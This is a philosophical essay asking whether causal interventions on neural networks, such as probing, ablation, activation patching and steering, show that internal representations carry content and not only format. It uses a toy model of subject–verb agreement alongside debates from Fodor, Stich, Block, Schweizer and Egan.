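# Can causal interventions show that neural representations carry content and not only format?

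## Content, vehicle, format and the interventions that act on them

In a causal intervention on a neural network, a researcher changes the network's internal state while it runs and observes the effect on its output. A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. Researchers delete parts of these lists, edit them, or copy them from one run into another, and conclude from the results that the network *represents* a board position, a concept or the grammatical number of a noun. A state that represents something is about that thing and can represent it correctly or incorrectly. Since around 1980, philosophers of mind have disputed whether a state's being about something can cause anything in a system whose every step follows from the form of its states. If it cannot, the experiments may show how a network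 encodes things but leave open what its states are about.

### A model with two numbers

A language model is a network that takes in a text and gives every possible next word a probability. After "The key", a competent model of English gives "is" a higher probability than "are", and after "The keys" it gives "are" the higher probability. This pattern, called subject–verb agreement, suits experimenters because the right answer is rarely in doubt and they can test for it by comparing two probabilities. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes a pioneering 2016 study by Linzen and colleagues, which included sentences with subjects like "The keys to the cabinet", where a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly choose "is".

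An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. Real activations are long (512 numbers in one of the smallest models that researchers study), so suppose a toy model with a layer of only two units, whose activations after four inputs are these:

- "The key": (−2, 0)
- "The keys": (0, 2)
- "The child": (0, −2)
- "The children": (2, 0)

The later layers add the two numbers, *x* and *y*, to get a margin, *m* = *x* + *y*. They give "are" a probability of 1/(1 + e^−m^) and "is" the rest. "The key" has a margin of −2, so "are" gets 0.12. "The keys" has a margin of +2, so "are" gets 0.88. "The child" gives the same result as "the key", and "the children" gives the same result as "the keys".

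The sum of the two units separates singular from plural perfectly, but neither unit does so alone, because a value of 0 on either unit occurs with both. If we plot the activations as points on a plane, the plural ones lie further along the diagonal that runs up and to the right. Researchers call this a *direction* in activation space, meaning a fixed set of proportions, here (1, 1), along which an activation can lie further forward or back. The other diagonal, (1, −1), separates the living from the lifeless, because *x* − *y* is +2 for the child and the children and −2 for the key and the keys. Each unit contributes to both distinctions, so the toy model has a *distributed representation* of each, a pattern over many units that all serve several representations at once.

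### Reading activations and changing them

The oldest way to find such directions is the *probe*, a small model trained to read a property off activations. Given many activations labelled "singular" or "plural", a probe for the toy model would soon learn that a positive sum means plural. A probe for living things would do just as well using the difference *x* − *y*, even though the later layers never compute that difference and the choice of verb does not depend on it. Millière calls probing correlational, since a probe can detect a property that the network does not use. He cites work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed information about properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not always have a large effect on the model's performance. A powerful probe may also score well because it has memorised its training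 set. Hewitt and Liang therefore also trained probes on shuffled labels, to see how much of the score remained when there was no real property to detect.

To learn what a network uses, researchers have to intervene on it. *Ablation* removes a component or the information in it. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) defines *activation patching*, also called an interchange intervention, as replacing a component's activation in one run with its activation from another. *Steering* adds a chosen multiple of a direction to the activation, often at every word the model produces. The table shows each intervention applied to the toy model while it processes "The key".

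| Intervention on "The key" | New activation | Margin | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, 0) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Ablate the number direction | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Patch in the whole activation of "The children" | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Patch in only its position along the number direction | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Patch in only the first unit from "The keys" | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |
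| Patch in only the living/lifeless position from "The child" | (0, −2) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Steer by 1.5 × (1, 1) | (−0.5, 1.5) | 1 | 0.73 |

The activation of "The key", (−2, 0), is the sum of −1 × (1, 1), its position on the number diagonal, and −1 × (1, −1), its position on the other diagonal. For "The children", both multipliers are +1. The patch along the number direction replaces the first multiplier of "The key" with that of "The children" and keeps the second. This gives (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which is the activation of "The keys", so the subject becomes plural but stays inanimate. Patching in the whole activation of "The children" has the same effect on the verb but changes both properties, so a researcher could not tell from that patch alone which property mattered.

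Large models behave rather like the toy. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for the directions that govern is/are/was/were in six language models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion, and found a single axis at a late layer in each. The score was the chance that a model's preference for plural verbs is stronger after a plural prompt than after a singular one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Keeping only the axis and discarding the rest of the activation left the score at 0.91 or above. Reflecting activations to the opposite side of the axis lowered it to 0.10 or less. On "The key next to the cabinets", the reflection cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Under steering, GPT-2 Medium continued a line of the Declaration of Independence with "all men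 is created equal", and the errors extended to verbs that had not been used to find the axis. The result of removing the axis does not fit the toy. The score fell to 0.25 or lower, whereas cleanly erasing number should leave it near 0.5, so what remained in the activation favoured the wrong verb.

The location of the intervention also matters. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao (2023) found that BERT, an older model, encodes number at the subject's position in the first layer, across several words in the middle layers, and at the verb's position in the last layer. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) narrows the search by patching attention heads, the components that move information between word positions, one at a time. Its two prompts differ only in the subject pronoun and the matching verb form.

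### Vehicle, content, format and syntax

All of these experiments act on a *vehicle*, the internal state or pattern of states that represents something. In the toy model, the vehicle is the activation's position along (1, 1). Its *content* is what it represents, which determines what would make it accurate or inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* illustrates this with the belief that Emmanuel Macron is French, which is true if he is French and false if he is not. On the natural reading, a positive position along (1, 1) has the content that the subject is plural. Suppose "The key to the cabinets" produced the activation (0, 1). The state would then represent the subject as plural, though "key" is singular, and the model would give "are" a probability of 0.73. Philosophers call this *misrepresentation*, and most of them want any theory of content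 to allow for it.

*Format* is how a vehicle encodes its content. The toy model uses an axis with two poles, negative for singular and positive for plural. Another model might leave singular nouns unmarked at 0 and add something only for plurals. In a third, singular nouns might lie near the centre of the plane and plural ones anywhere on a ring around it. No single direction would then carry number, and the later layers would have to compute a distance. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani argue in *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* that formats should be understood in computational terms like these, and they warn against borrowing too much from sentences, pictures and maps. One network may well use several formats. Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* that language models carry some content in directions and some in the distances between activations, which attention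 heads can compute.

The format of a representation affects what an intervention on it does. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied agreement in Pythia-70M using sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a short list of entries from a large dictionary of directions. Removing the plural entries from plural nouns made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to singular nouns pushed it towards plural ones. The entries for singular had much less effect. They conclude that the model marks plural and mostly leaves singular as the default. In a format like that, deleting the number information from "The keys" gives the model a singular noun, rather than leaving it undecided as in the toy.

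The vehicle can change while content and format stay the same. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe a network that encodes three concepts, including "noun" and "singular", as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If we change these vectors to (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1) and adjust the weights to match, the network behaves exactly as before, provided that no nonlinear step intervenes. Schiffman observed something close to this in three small networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. The three-dimensional subspaces that the networks used to perform the task were almost at right angles to one another, yet after alignment their contents correlated at about 0.99.

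The last of the four terms, *syntax*, refers to the properties of a vehicle that processing responds to, described without mentioning content. In the toy model, the syntax is the pair of numbers and the rule that adds them. Someone who had never heard of English could predict every output from it. Format differs from syntax because describing how a state encodes plurality requires mentioning plurality. The word "syntax" comes from logic and suggests strings of symbols. Many researchers deny that neural networks contain such strings, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of these researchers accept the broader thesis that computation is insensitive to meaning.

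Machine-learning papers tend to use the word "features" for both vehicle and content. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two founding papers of the field. Olah and colleagues write that "Features are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of a network. Elhage and colleagues give the colour red and a dog's snout as features, and those are in the picture or in the world. So "the model has a plural feature" may mean that it has a direction such as (1, 1), or that it picks up on the plurality of nouns. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the ambiguity merges two research questions, what a model represents and which of its parts do the representing. It also makes it easy to move from a claim about the vehicle to a claim about the content without noticing. A researcher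 who ablates "the plural feature" has removed a direction, but describing it that way makes it sound as though she has shown something about plurality.

### Screening off and causal relevance

Two tests for whether a property matters recur throughout the debate. The older one is statistical. A property *S* *screens off* a property *M* from an effect *E* when

P(E | S and M) = P(E | S),

although *M* by itself does predict *E*, so that P(E | M) differs from P(E). A falling barometer predicts a storm. Once one knows the air pressure, the barometer adds nothing, and so the pressure screens off the barometer reading from the storm.

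The other test comes from the interventionist account of causation, which philosophers associate with James Woodward. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a mathematical counterpart. A property is *causally relevant* to an effect if some intervention on it would change the effect. In Pearl's notation, *X* is relevant to *E* if P(E | do(X = a)) differs from P(E | do(X = b)) for some values *a* and *b*, where "do" means that someone sets *X* from outside rather than observing it at that value. The intervention may affect *E* only through *X*. Pushing the barometer's needle down does not cause a storm, so the reading fails this test as well.

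A later link in a causal chain can screen off an earlier one, so a variable that is screened off may still be a cause. Suppose half of the toy model's inputs are plural, so that "are" has a probability of 0.5 overall and 0.88 given the word "keys". Once we know that the activation is (0, 2), the probability is 0.88, and learning that the word was "keys" does not change it. The activation therefore screens off the word from the verb. But changing "key" to "keys" in the prompt raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88, so the word is a cause that works through the activation. An equality between probabilities therefore doesn't show whether the screened-off variable is an earlier cause, like the word, or a mere symptom, like the barometer reading.

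Content can replace the word in the formula. Anyone who knows the two numbers can compute 0.88 without knowing what they stand for, and the argument that only form has causal effects starts from this fact. The interventionist test is harder to apply to content because it requires an intervention that sets what a state represents, and every experiment described so far sets numbers.

### Three questions and four positions

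Disputes over whether a network "represents" grammatical number often run together three questions that can receive different answers.

One question is whether the state has any content at all. The tension in a bicycle's brake cable transmits an effect from the hand to the brake, but nobody supposes that the tension is about the hand. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, report a similar argument by Krakauer and Ramsey that accounts treating neural states as "causal mediators", with no content, can often explain and predict as well as accounts treating them as representations. Moving an activation into another network does not remove this doubt. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), which studies such transfers, notes that the internal consistency of a symbol system does not establish that its symbols connect to anything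 outside it.

If a state does have content, we still need to determine which content it has. The position along (1, 1) might represent that the subject is grammatically plural, that there is more than one key, or that a plural verb comes next. These coincide in nearly every sentence, though "scissors" takes "are" even for a single pair. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws here on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. A state is causally and statistically related to many things at once, and a theory has to explain why it represents one of them. Interventions do not always help. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a dictionary entry that strongly promoted plural verbs whenever they switched it on at the end of sentences such as "The dogs that the woman sees". In ordinary runs, however, its strength followed the noun inside the clause, here "woman", and the model did not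 use it to make the main verb agree, so the entry's effects suggest a different content from its usual causes.

The remaining question is whether that content makes a causal difference. A person who wants water walks to the sink and one who wants orange juice walks to the refrigerator, and it seems clear that what they want explains where they go. But someone can accept that a state has a definite content and still deny that the content has any effect, if the state's form is enough to produce everything the state causes.

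Four positions give different answers. The first is that only the form of internal states has causal effects, so content, even where it exists, adds nothing to what a system does. The second is that content is the theorist's commentary on a computation, which helps explain the computation to people but is not part of the mechanism. The third is that content passes the interventionist test, because changing what a state represents would change what the system goes on to do. The fourth is that content is information that a system carries and uses, so experiments on how the system uses information are evidence about content.

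## The argument that form does all the causal work

The philosopher Fred Dretske used a soprano to illustrate how meaning can fail to have effects. Her high notes may shatter a glass, but, as *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes him, "their meaning is irrelevant to their having this effect". The same notes sung on nonsense syllables would break the glass too. Those who hold that only form has causal effects think every internal state of a computing system is like the soprano's notes. Dretske himself went on to look for cases in which meaning does matter.

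The toy model for subject–verb agreement shows why. A *forward pass* is a single run of an input through the layers. Once the model has computed the activation (0, 2) for "The keys", the rest of the pass uses only that activation and the *weights*, the fixed numbers that determine how each layer transforms the one before. Learning that (0, 2) means that the subject is plural leaves the probability of "are" where it was:

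P("are" | activation, weights, and the activation means "plural") = P("are" | activation, weights) = 0.88.

Content, however, does not screen off the activation. "The keys" and "The children" both give "are" a probability of 0.88, but "The key to the cabinets", which the model misreads as plural, gives it 0.73. If the model meets all three phrases equally often, someone who knows only that the current state means "plural" should expect "are" with a probability of 0.83, the average. Someone who knows the activation can predict more accurately. *Is There a Problem with Mental Causation?* (Beakley 2002) makes this asymmetry part of the definition of screening off, following the philosophers of science Hans Reichenbach and Wesley Salmon.

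### Fodor, Stich and Block

The argument grew out of an idea that Jerry Fodor, its first champion, considered favorable to meaning. In "Methodological Solipsism" (1980), he defended the view that thinking is computation over symbols in the head. His *formality condition* held that mental processes "have access only to formal (nonsemantic) properties" of mental representations (quoted in Devitt 1991, *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*). He compared a symbol's syntax to the shape of a key, which determines the locks it will open. A machine that infers "P" from "P and Q" by responding to shapes will never go from a truth to a falsehood by that step, although nothing in the machine understands either sentence. Computers thus showed how a physical device could process symbols in ways that fit their meanings without detecting those meanings.

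According to Aydede (1993), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, the worry that content has no causal role goes back at least to Stephen Stich's "autonomy argument", presented in a 1978 paper. Stich argued from the principle that psychology should explain what a person does by properties that depend only on the person's current internal physical state. His 1983 book, *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, turned this into the *syntactic theory of mind*. Under this theory, psychologists map each cognitive state to an abstract syntactic object, then use the syntax of those objects to describe how the states affect one another and how they connect with stimuli and behaviour. The resulting psychological laws don't refer to what anyone believes or wants.

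Aydede finds two independent claims in Stich's book. Stich held that ascriptions of content are too vague and too dependent on the observer for science, because we judge what others believe by how similar they are to us. A psychology built on content would therefore miss generalisations about young children and about people whose minds work differently from ours. He also held that psychology does not need content, because syntax is enough. The causal argument depends only on the claim about syntax, so it would be unaffected even if we could state the content of every belief exactly.

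Fodor accepted the formality condition and still thought that the laws of psychology mention content. Stich asked how he could have both. According to Devitt, Fodor answered that Stich had overlooked a difference of level. It is roughly a law that tall parents have tall children, yet the mechanism behind that law involves genes, and height plays no part in how the genes work. Similarly, a law about beliefs could hold because of mechanisms that respond only to syntax. Devitt finds this answer too easy as it stands, since one could rescue any discredited theory by assigning it to another level. He requires the higher level to explain something that the lower one does not, and its properties to depend on those of the lower one.

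Block (1990), in *Can the mind change the world?*, stated the problem as a "Paradox of the Causal Efficacy of Content", which Figdor (2008) quotes in *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*. It consists of three claims that all seem true but seem incompatible: the content of a thought is causally relevant to its effects; content reduces to the meanings of internal representations; and internal processors are sensitive to the syntactic forms of those representations, not to their meanings. Block also applied the term "screened off" to properties that are present when a cause acts but are irrelevant to its effect. Figdor extracts a short argument from the paradox. Processors are sensitive to syntax and not to meaning, and the properties of a representation that have effects are the ones to which processors are sensitive, so meaning has no effects. As she points out, two different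 properties might both have effects, so anyone who uses the argument has to explain what syntax has that meaning lacks.

### The argument in premises

Crane (1992), in *Mental Causation and Mental Reality*, separates four reasons for doubting that minds have effects. The first three are that no strict laws cover mental events, that every physical effect already has a sufficient physical cause, and that properties defined by what they do, like being a mousetrap, have no effects of their own. The fourth is about meaning in particular. Crane asks how his relation to Chicago could be immediately responsible for what he does in London. He thinks only this doubt poses a genuine problem. If he is right, the argument from syntax is best stated without any premise about the completeness of physics.

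1. **Sufficiency.** The syntax of a system's internal state, together with the rules by which the system processes that state, fixes the probability of every output.
2. **Separateness.** Content is no part of the syntax or the rules. The same syntax could have had a different content, or none.
3. **No earlier role.** Content did not help to bring about the syntax or the rules.
4. **Exclusion.** If some properties screen off another property from an effect, and that property did not help to bring them about, it does not cause the effect.
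5. **Explanation.** A property that does not cause what a system does has no place in explaining it.

The first four premises imply that content does not cause a system's outputs. According to the fifth, a science of the system can leave content out.

The short argument that Figdor extracts from Block includes no premise like "content played no earlier role." Without such a premise, the argument would also prove that prompts have no effect on language models, because the activation screens off the word "keys" too.

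Hardly anyone disputes sufficiency for neural networks, because it describes how the software works, apart from small rounding differences between machines. If the argument is right, the interventions on the toy model show which numbers affect the verb but give no evidence about what those numbers are about.

The argument is also compatible with the state having content. The soprano's words have a definite meaning, but that meaning plays no part in breaking the glass. A better theory of how states get their content would therefore not weaken the argument unless it also gave content a causal role.

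Separateness carries more weight than it may seem to. Suppose that every state with the syntax *S* has the content *M*, so that nothing could have one without the other. Then "*S* and *M*" holds in exactly the cases where *S* holds, and

P(E | S and M) = P(E | S)

is true of any effect *E* whatever. The equation would tell us nothing about causes. The barometer was a more informative case, because its needle and the air pressure can come apart. To run the same kind of test on content, we need two systems with the same syntax and different contents.

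### Two identical systems with different contents

Hilary Putnam described such a pair in 1975. On a planet called Twin Earth, which otherwise resembles Earth, the liquid in the rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound from H₂O that looks and tastes the same. Oscar lives on Earth, and an exact internal duplicate of him lives on Twin Earth. Each calls the local liquid "water". Most philosophers agree that Oscar's thoughts are about H₂O and his twin's are about XYZ, so what the thoughts are about depends partly on where the thinkers live. Such content is called *wide content*. When thirsty, both twins reach for a glass in exactly the same way.

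The toy model can also have a twin. Imagine a community whose writing matches English letter for letter, but whose members use "keys" for a single key and "key" for several, with the meanings of their other words changed to fit. Their texts would contain the same strings at the same frequencies as English texts, so a network trained on them would end up with the same weights as one trained on English from the same starting point. After "The keys", both networks would compute (0, 2) and give "are" a probability of 0.88. Yet if the state is about how many keys there are, it represents several keys in the English network and one key in the other. The content differs while the syntax and the output stay the same.

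Figdor states the general form of the problem without mentioning computers. Two thinkers can have the same intrinsic physical properties and still differ in the contents of their ordinary mental states, so those contents do not *supervene* on those properties. If only intrinsic properties, or properties that supervene on them, can have effects, then content has none. This version supplies the missing contrast between syntax and meaning, since syntax is inside the system and wide content depends partly on things outside it. Fodor accepted that reasoning in 1987 and dismissed the idea of brain states whose identity depends on the environment as "mad" and "grotesque".

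Figdor replies that nobody has good scientific evidence for the assumption that all neural structures are intrinsic. If neuroscientists classify some of them partly by features of the thinker's environment, wide content might supervene on those structures and share their effects. She argues only that a computational theory leaves room for content to have effects, not that content has them. Her reply is hard to apply to the toy model, where the relevant structure is a pair of numbers that anyone can read without knowing where the network's text came from.

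One might also object that the twins behave differently. Oscar fetches H₂O and his twin fetches XYZ, while one network writes about several keys and the other about one. Described this way, the effects differ along with the contents. A defender of the argument will answer that the surroundings account for the whole difference. If we moved Oscar to Twin Earth, he would fetch XYZ at once, even though nothing in him had changed.

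### Schweizer and the projection of content

Schweizer, in *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, takes the argument further than Stich did. He starts from the mathematical theory of computation, in which a procedure is a finite list of instructions that someone can follow without knowing what the symbols mean. His main illustration is a machine that takes two symbols, each 0 or 1, and prints 1 if at least one of them is 1. If 1 stands for "true", the machine computes "or". If 1 stands for "false" and 0 for "true", the same machine prints "true" only when both inputs are true, so it computes "and". Nothing in the machine makes one reading correct. In Schweizer's view, there is no further fact about what the symbols mean, and the machine would run the same way if nobody interpreted them.

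He concludes that content is a gloss that outside theorists project onto a system. He can still accept that brains contain maps and other internal structures that mirror the world. For instance, he accepts the account of a group of neurons that computes the position of the eyes from their velocity, and he is happy for scientists to say that it "represents" eye position. He thinks this means only that evolution has calibrated the structure to something outside it, and that the structure affects the eyes through its physical and syntactic properties alone. By the same reasoning, he could accept every probing and patching result on grammatical number. On his view, the researchers would have found a direction calibrated to number, and "representation" would be a convenient word for that.

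Schweizer argues that if wide content has effects, then either something acts on the system without changing anything inside it, which would be mysterious, or the theorist has implicitly redrawn the system's boundaries to include part of its surroundings. He gives the example of a laptop left in strong sunlight. The sun can disturb its calculations, but only by heating its components, and engineers can explain this without a notion of wide content.

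The "and/or" example shows that a machine's workings do not determine its interpretation, but something else might. Philosophers who believe in wide content will say that the machine's history or surroundings determine which reading is correct. Schweizer replies that the outside factors then fix the interpretation, and that content is no longer a property of the cognitive structure itself. This reply supports the claim that content has no effects, but it gives less support to the stronger claim that content exists only in the theorist's interpretation. Whether a banknote is genuine depends on where it was printed, and is a matter of fact even though no vending machine can detect that history.

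The stronger claim also has a drawback. If, as Schweizer says, there is no sense in which anyone could be wrong about what an internal state is really about, then a network cannot misrepresent anything either. When the toy model computes (0, 1) after "The key to the cabinets", we could still say that it goes on to favour a verb that speakers of English would correct, but only as a manner of speaking could we say that its internal state was mistaken about the noun.

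### Whether the argument proves too much

A network's activations exist as patterns of electric charge in computer chips, and different chips can hold the same activation in different patterns. The exact electrical state of the chip running the toy model, together with the laws of physics, fixes the probability of "are". Adding that the activation is (0, 2) does not change that probability. The activation is a different property from the electrical state, since another chip could have the same activation without the same electrical state, and it did not cause the electrical state. By the exclusion premise, then, the activation has no effect on the verb. If physics screens off syntax just as syntax screens off content, the argument implies that form does none of the causal work rather than all of it.

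Some of the argument's supporters come close to accepting this. In a passage that Crane quotes, Block held that when a property consists in having some other properties that play a certain causal role, "it is the non-functional properties that are standardly the causally relevant ones". Being a mousetrap is one such functional property. The wood, the spring and the cheese kill the mouse, and on Block's view the fact that they make up a mousetrap has no further effect. Devitt points out that being a noun is a matter of how a word relates to other words, and that a spoken and a written sentence can share their syntax while having almost nothing physical in common. Syntax in this sense is functional, so by Block's reasoning it has no effects either.

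Crane doubts that the distinction between functional and other properties can support this argument. Potential energy is a functional property in Newton's formulation of mechanics but a basic one in Lagrange's later formulation. Whether potential energy has effects can hardly depend on which formulation we use.

Defenders of the argument can use Fodor's example of a key to explain how syntax can have effects even though the physical properties of the chip do too. A key's shape is nothing over and above the arrangement of its metal, so the two do not compete to open the lock. An activation is likewise nothing over and above the charges in the chip. Wide content is different, because inspecting the charges would not reveal whether (0, 2) stands for one key or several. On this reply, one property excludes another only if the second does not supervene on the first. Syntax is therefore not excluded,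 but neither is any content that supervened on a system's syntax, so the argument would show only that wide content has no effects.

Another reply is to vary the properties one at a time. If we move the toy model to a different chip, the electrical state changes, but the activation stays at (0, 2) and the probability stays at 0.88. If we retrain it on the twin community's texts, the content changes, but the probability is still 0.88. If we change the activation from (0, 2) to (0, 1), the state still represents the subject as plural, but the probability drops to 0.73. So the output depends on the activation in a way that it doesn't depend on the hardware or the content.

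This answer is better, but the same test also rules out the exact activation as the cause. Changing (0, 2) to (2, 0) doesn't change the output, so by this standard the cause is the margin, *x* + *y*. And if we only want to explain why the model prefers "are" to "is", the size of the margin doesn't matter either, as long as it is positive. We took a positive margin to mean "plural", so among networks trained on English, the property that makes the difference to the preference occurs together with the property of meaning "plural". The two occur separately only in the imagined twins. The reply also replaces screening off with the interventionist's test of a cause, which is what would happen if we changed each property.

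Aydede raises a difficulty about what "syntax" means when we compare two systems. Stich needed a rule for when states in two heads are of the same syntactic type. He rejected physical shape as hopeless and content as unscientific, and settled on causal role, so that two states are of the same type if they interact in the same way with stimuli, other states and behaviour. But a belief's causal role depends on the person's other beliefs, and Stich had objected to content partly because it has the same dependence. Neural networks have a similar problem. Schiffman's three small networks did the same task with raw numbers that had little in common. If syntax means the raw numbers, we cannot use it to describe what the three networks share. We could instead define it as the role that the numbers play, but then syntax is a functional property and Block's reasoning applies to it. The difficulty does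 not refute the argument as applied to a single network, but it makes the contrast between syntax and content less clear than the argument suggests.

### Explaining an effect without producing it

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a compromise in papers from 1988 and 1990. They accept a form of exclusion, saying in a passage that Beakley quotes that we dismiss a property as causally irrelevant by "completely explaining the effect in terms of properties distinct from" it. But they hold that a property dismissed in this way can still help explain the effect. When water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks, particular molecules break the bonds in the glass. The water's temperature does not push on the glass alongside them, but it all but guarantees that some molecules or other will strike hard enough, so it explains why the flask cracked. Jackson and Pettit call this a *program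 explanation*, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that certain things happen in the machine without itself doing the electrical work.

On this account, meaning "plural" relates to the activation roughly as temperature relates to the molecules. In the toy model, any state that represents the subject as plural has an activation with a positive sum, and any such activation makes "are" the more likely verb. The explanation in terms of content also includes a fact that the exact numbers leave out, which is that the model would still have preferred "are" if the activation had been (2, 0) instead of (0, 2). Patching can test this by replacing one plural activation with another and checking whether the model still prefers "are".

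On this compromise, content can program for the verb only while we hold the training background fixed, because meaning "plural" ensures a positive sum only in networks trained on English. In a network trained on the twin community's texts, the state that stands for several keys has a negative sum and leads to "is". This condition is less damaging than it sounds, because an activation also leads to a given verb only while we hold the weights fixed.

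This compromise may not give content enough of a role. Figdor counts Jackson and Pettit among those who relegate content to a second-class status. Beakley objects, more basically, that their exclusion rule relies on an undefined notion of a complete explanation. If two sets of properties each explained an effect completely, the rule would let each exclude the other. He finds the same gap throughout the literature on the causal powers of the mental. Jaegwon Kim, who made exclusion arguments famous, openly declined to define the notion. Block considered two accounts of causation, one based on laws and one on counterfactuals, and any argument that content causes nothing needs a clear notion of a cause to be clear itself.

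### What the other positions deny

Philosophers who regard content as the theorist's commentary reject the premise about explanation. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes Frances Egan, the leading defender of this view, as a realist about the vehicles of representation and an anti-realist about their content. She can agree with Schweizer that content does nothing inside the system and still hold that it helps people understand what the system computes.

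Those who think that content passes the interventionist test reject exclusion. They accept that the activation makes the content redundant as a predictor, but they deny that this settles whether content is a cause. Harbecke and colleagues argue similarly in *From computational indeterminacy to the causal relevance of mental content*. They accept the premise of what they call the "sensitivity argument", that computation does not respond to content, but argue that it does not follow that content is causally irrelevant. Their argument relies on the fact that one physical state can carry out several computations at once. Schweizer's "and/or" machine is based on the same fact, but he uses it for the opposite purpose.

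People who hold that content is information a system uses reject the premise that content played no earlier role. The weights, and with them the rule that adds *x* and *y*, are fixed during a single forward pass, but training produced them. On their view, training made the later layers add the two numbers because the sum carried information about the subject. Dretske's own theory has this structure. Defenders of the argument can answer that training is also a formal process, which adjusts numbers in response to other numbers, and that the twin community's texts would have produced the same weights. This answer is strong if the content is how many keys there are, which differs between the two communities, but much weaker if the content is only that the noun belongs to the class that takes "are", which is true of "keys" in both.

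## The view that content is only the theorist's commentary

Frances Egan accepts much of the argument from syntax. She agrees with Fodor that computational processes respond only to the formal properties of internal states, and she thinks a finished theory of a mental mechanism could do without content as we ordinarily understand it. But she also thinks scientists have good reasons to keep saying that a brain cell represents an edge. She set this out in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), and her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation* extends it to everyday talk about beliefs. On her account, the vehicles of representation are real structures that cause behaviour, while their content belongs to a *gloss*, an informal characterisation that theorists add because it serves their purposes.

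### The adder

Egan's standard example is a machine that adds two numbers. She describes it with two mappings. The *realization function* sorts the machine's physical states into vehicles and ignores differences that do not affect the processing. In an electronic adder, every voltage between 1.9 and 2.1 might count as the same vehicle. The *interpretation function* then assigns a number to each vehicle. The machine computes addition if the states that map to *n* and *m* cause it to enter the state that maps to *n* + *m*, so that the states for 2 and 3 lead to the state for 5. The numbers describe a causal pattern that holds entirely among the physical states and the vehicles they realise.

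The toy model contains an adder in this sense. After "The keys", its two units are in states we interpret as 0 and 2, and these lead to a third state we interpret as the margin, 2. Egan calls such numbers the *mathematical content* of the states. She calls a description *function-theoretic* if it identifies a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes. Such descriptions are useful because they put the mechanism in a class people already understand. In one theory of how we plan a reach, for instance, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. Egan points out that a sailor who knows the way from his home port to both his ship and a buried treasure could use the same subtraction to set his course.

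A neural network's weights already define a mathematical function, but a list of millions of multiplications explains very little. Egan has in mind the kind of description that explains much more, such as "It adds two numbers and prefers 'are' if the sum is positive."

### Marr's filter

Her main perceptual example comes from David Marr's theory of early vision. One component of the visual system takes in the intensity of the light at each point of the retinal image. It blurs the image slightly to remove noise and then computes how quickly the slope of the intensity is changing. Mathematicians call the whole operation the Laplacian of a Gaussian. Suppose that one row of the blurred image has the intensities 10, 10, 12, 18, 20 and 20. In one dimension, the calculation at each point is

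left neighbour − 2 × (value at the point) + right neighbour,

which gives 2, 4, −4 and −2 for the four points in the middle. The sign changes between the 12 and the 18, where the light changes most steeply. Marr's theory uses these changes of sign, or *zero-crossings*, to find edges.

The calculation can be described without mentioning edges. It would be the same if the six numbers measured sound, and Egan thinks it plausible that each sense has a filter of this kind. To explain how the filter helps an animal to see, a theorist has to add facts about the animal's surroundings. In our world, steep changes in light that occur at the same place at several scales usually mark the boundary of an object or a change in its surface or lighting. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan calls such facts the *ecological component* of the theory. The ecological component, the mathematical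 function, the algorithm and the vehicles make up what she calls the *theory proper*. She holds that the theory proper is enough to explain why the animal usually sees what is where, and why it occasionally fails.

"This state represents an edge" is part of the gloss. Scientists need the gloss because they began with a question about seeing, and an animal can see its surroundings correctly or incorrectly. Egan explains in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that attributing content lets us divide the filter's runs into accurate ones and mistakes. In poor light, a shadow may affect the filter as an edge normally would. The filter still computes the same function, but we say it has misrepresented the shadow as an edge because this time the calculation did not help the animal to see. Attributing content can also stand in for a theory that nobody has worked out yet, as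 when a scientist labels an unknown structure an edge detector and then looks for it.

In Egan's version of the Twin Earth story, light behaves differently on Twin Earth, and a mechanism identical to one of ours responds to shadows where ours responds to edges. Responding to shadows happens to help the animals there see. A publisher asks for a textbook that will sell on both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. The new edition needs long appendices to explain how edgedows relate to seeing on each planet, and sales on Earth collapse. The mechanism was the same all along, and the author chose "edge" or "edgedow" to suit the readers. Similarly, one account of the mechanism would cover both the toy model and its twin, and each community would add its own gloss.

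Egan treats disputes about which content a state has in a similar way. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the state that makes a frog shoot out its tongue represents a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing. She thinks the answer depends on what we want to explain. "Fly" suits a study of the frog's place in its environment, while "small dark moving thing" suits a study of how its visual system works.

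### How Egan would read a patching experiment

Egan's examples come mostly from brains, but what follows applies her account to language models. Her definition of a vehicle allows this, because patterns of activation over a network's hidden units can be vehicles if they play a causal role in the capacity under study and a gloss assigns them content.

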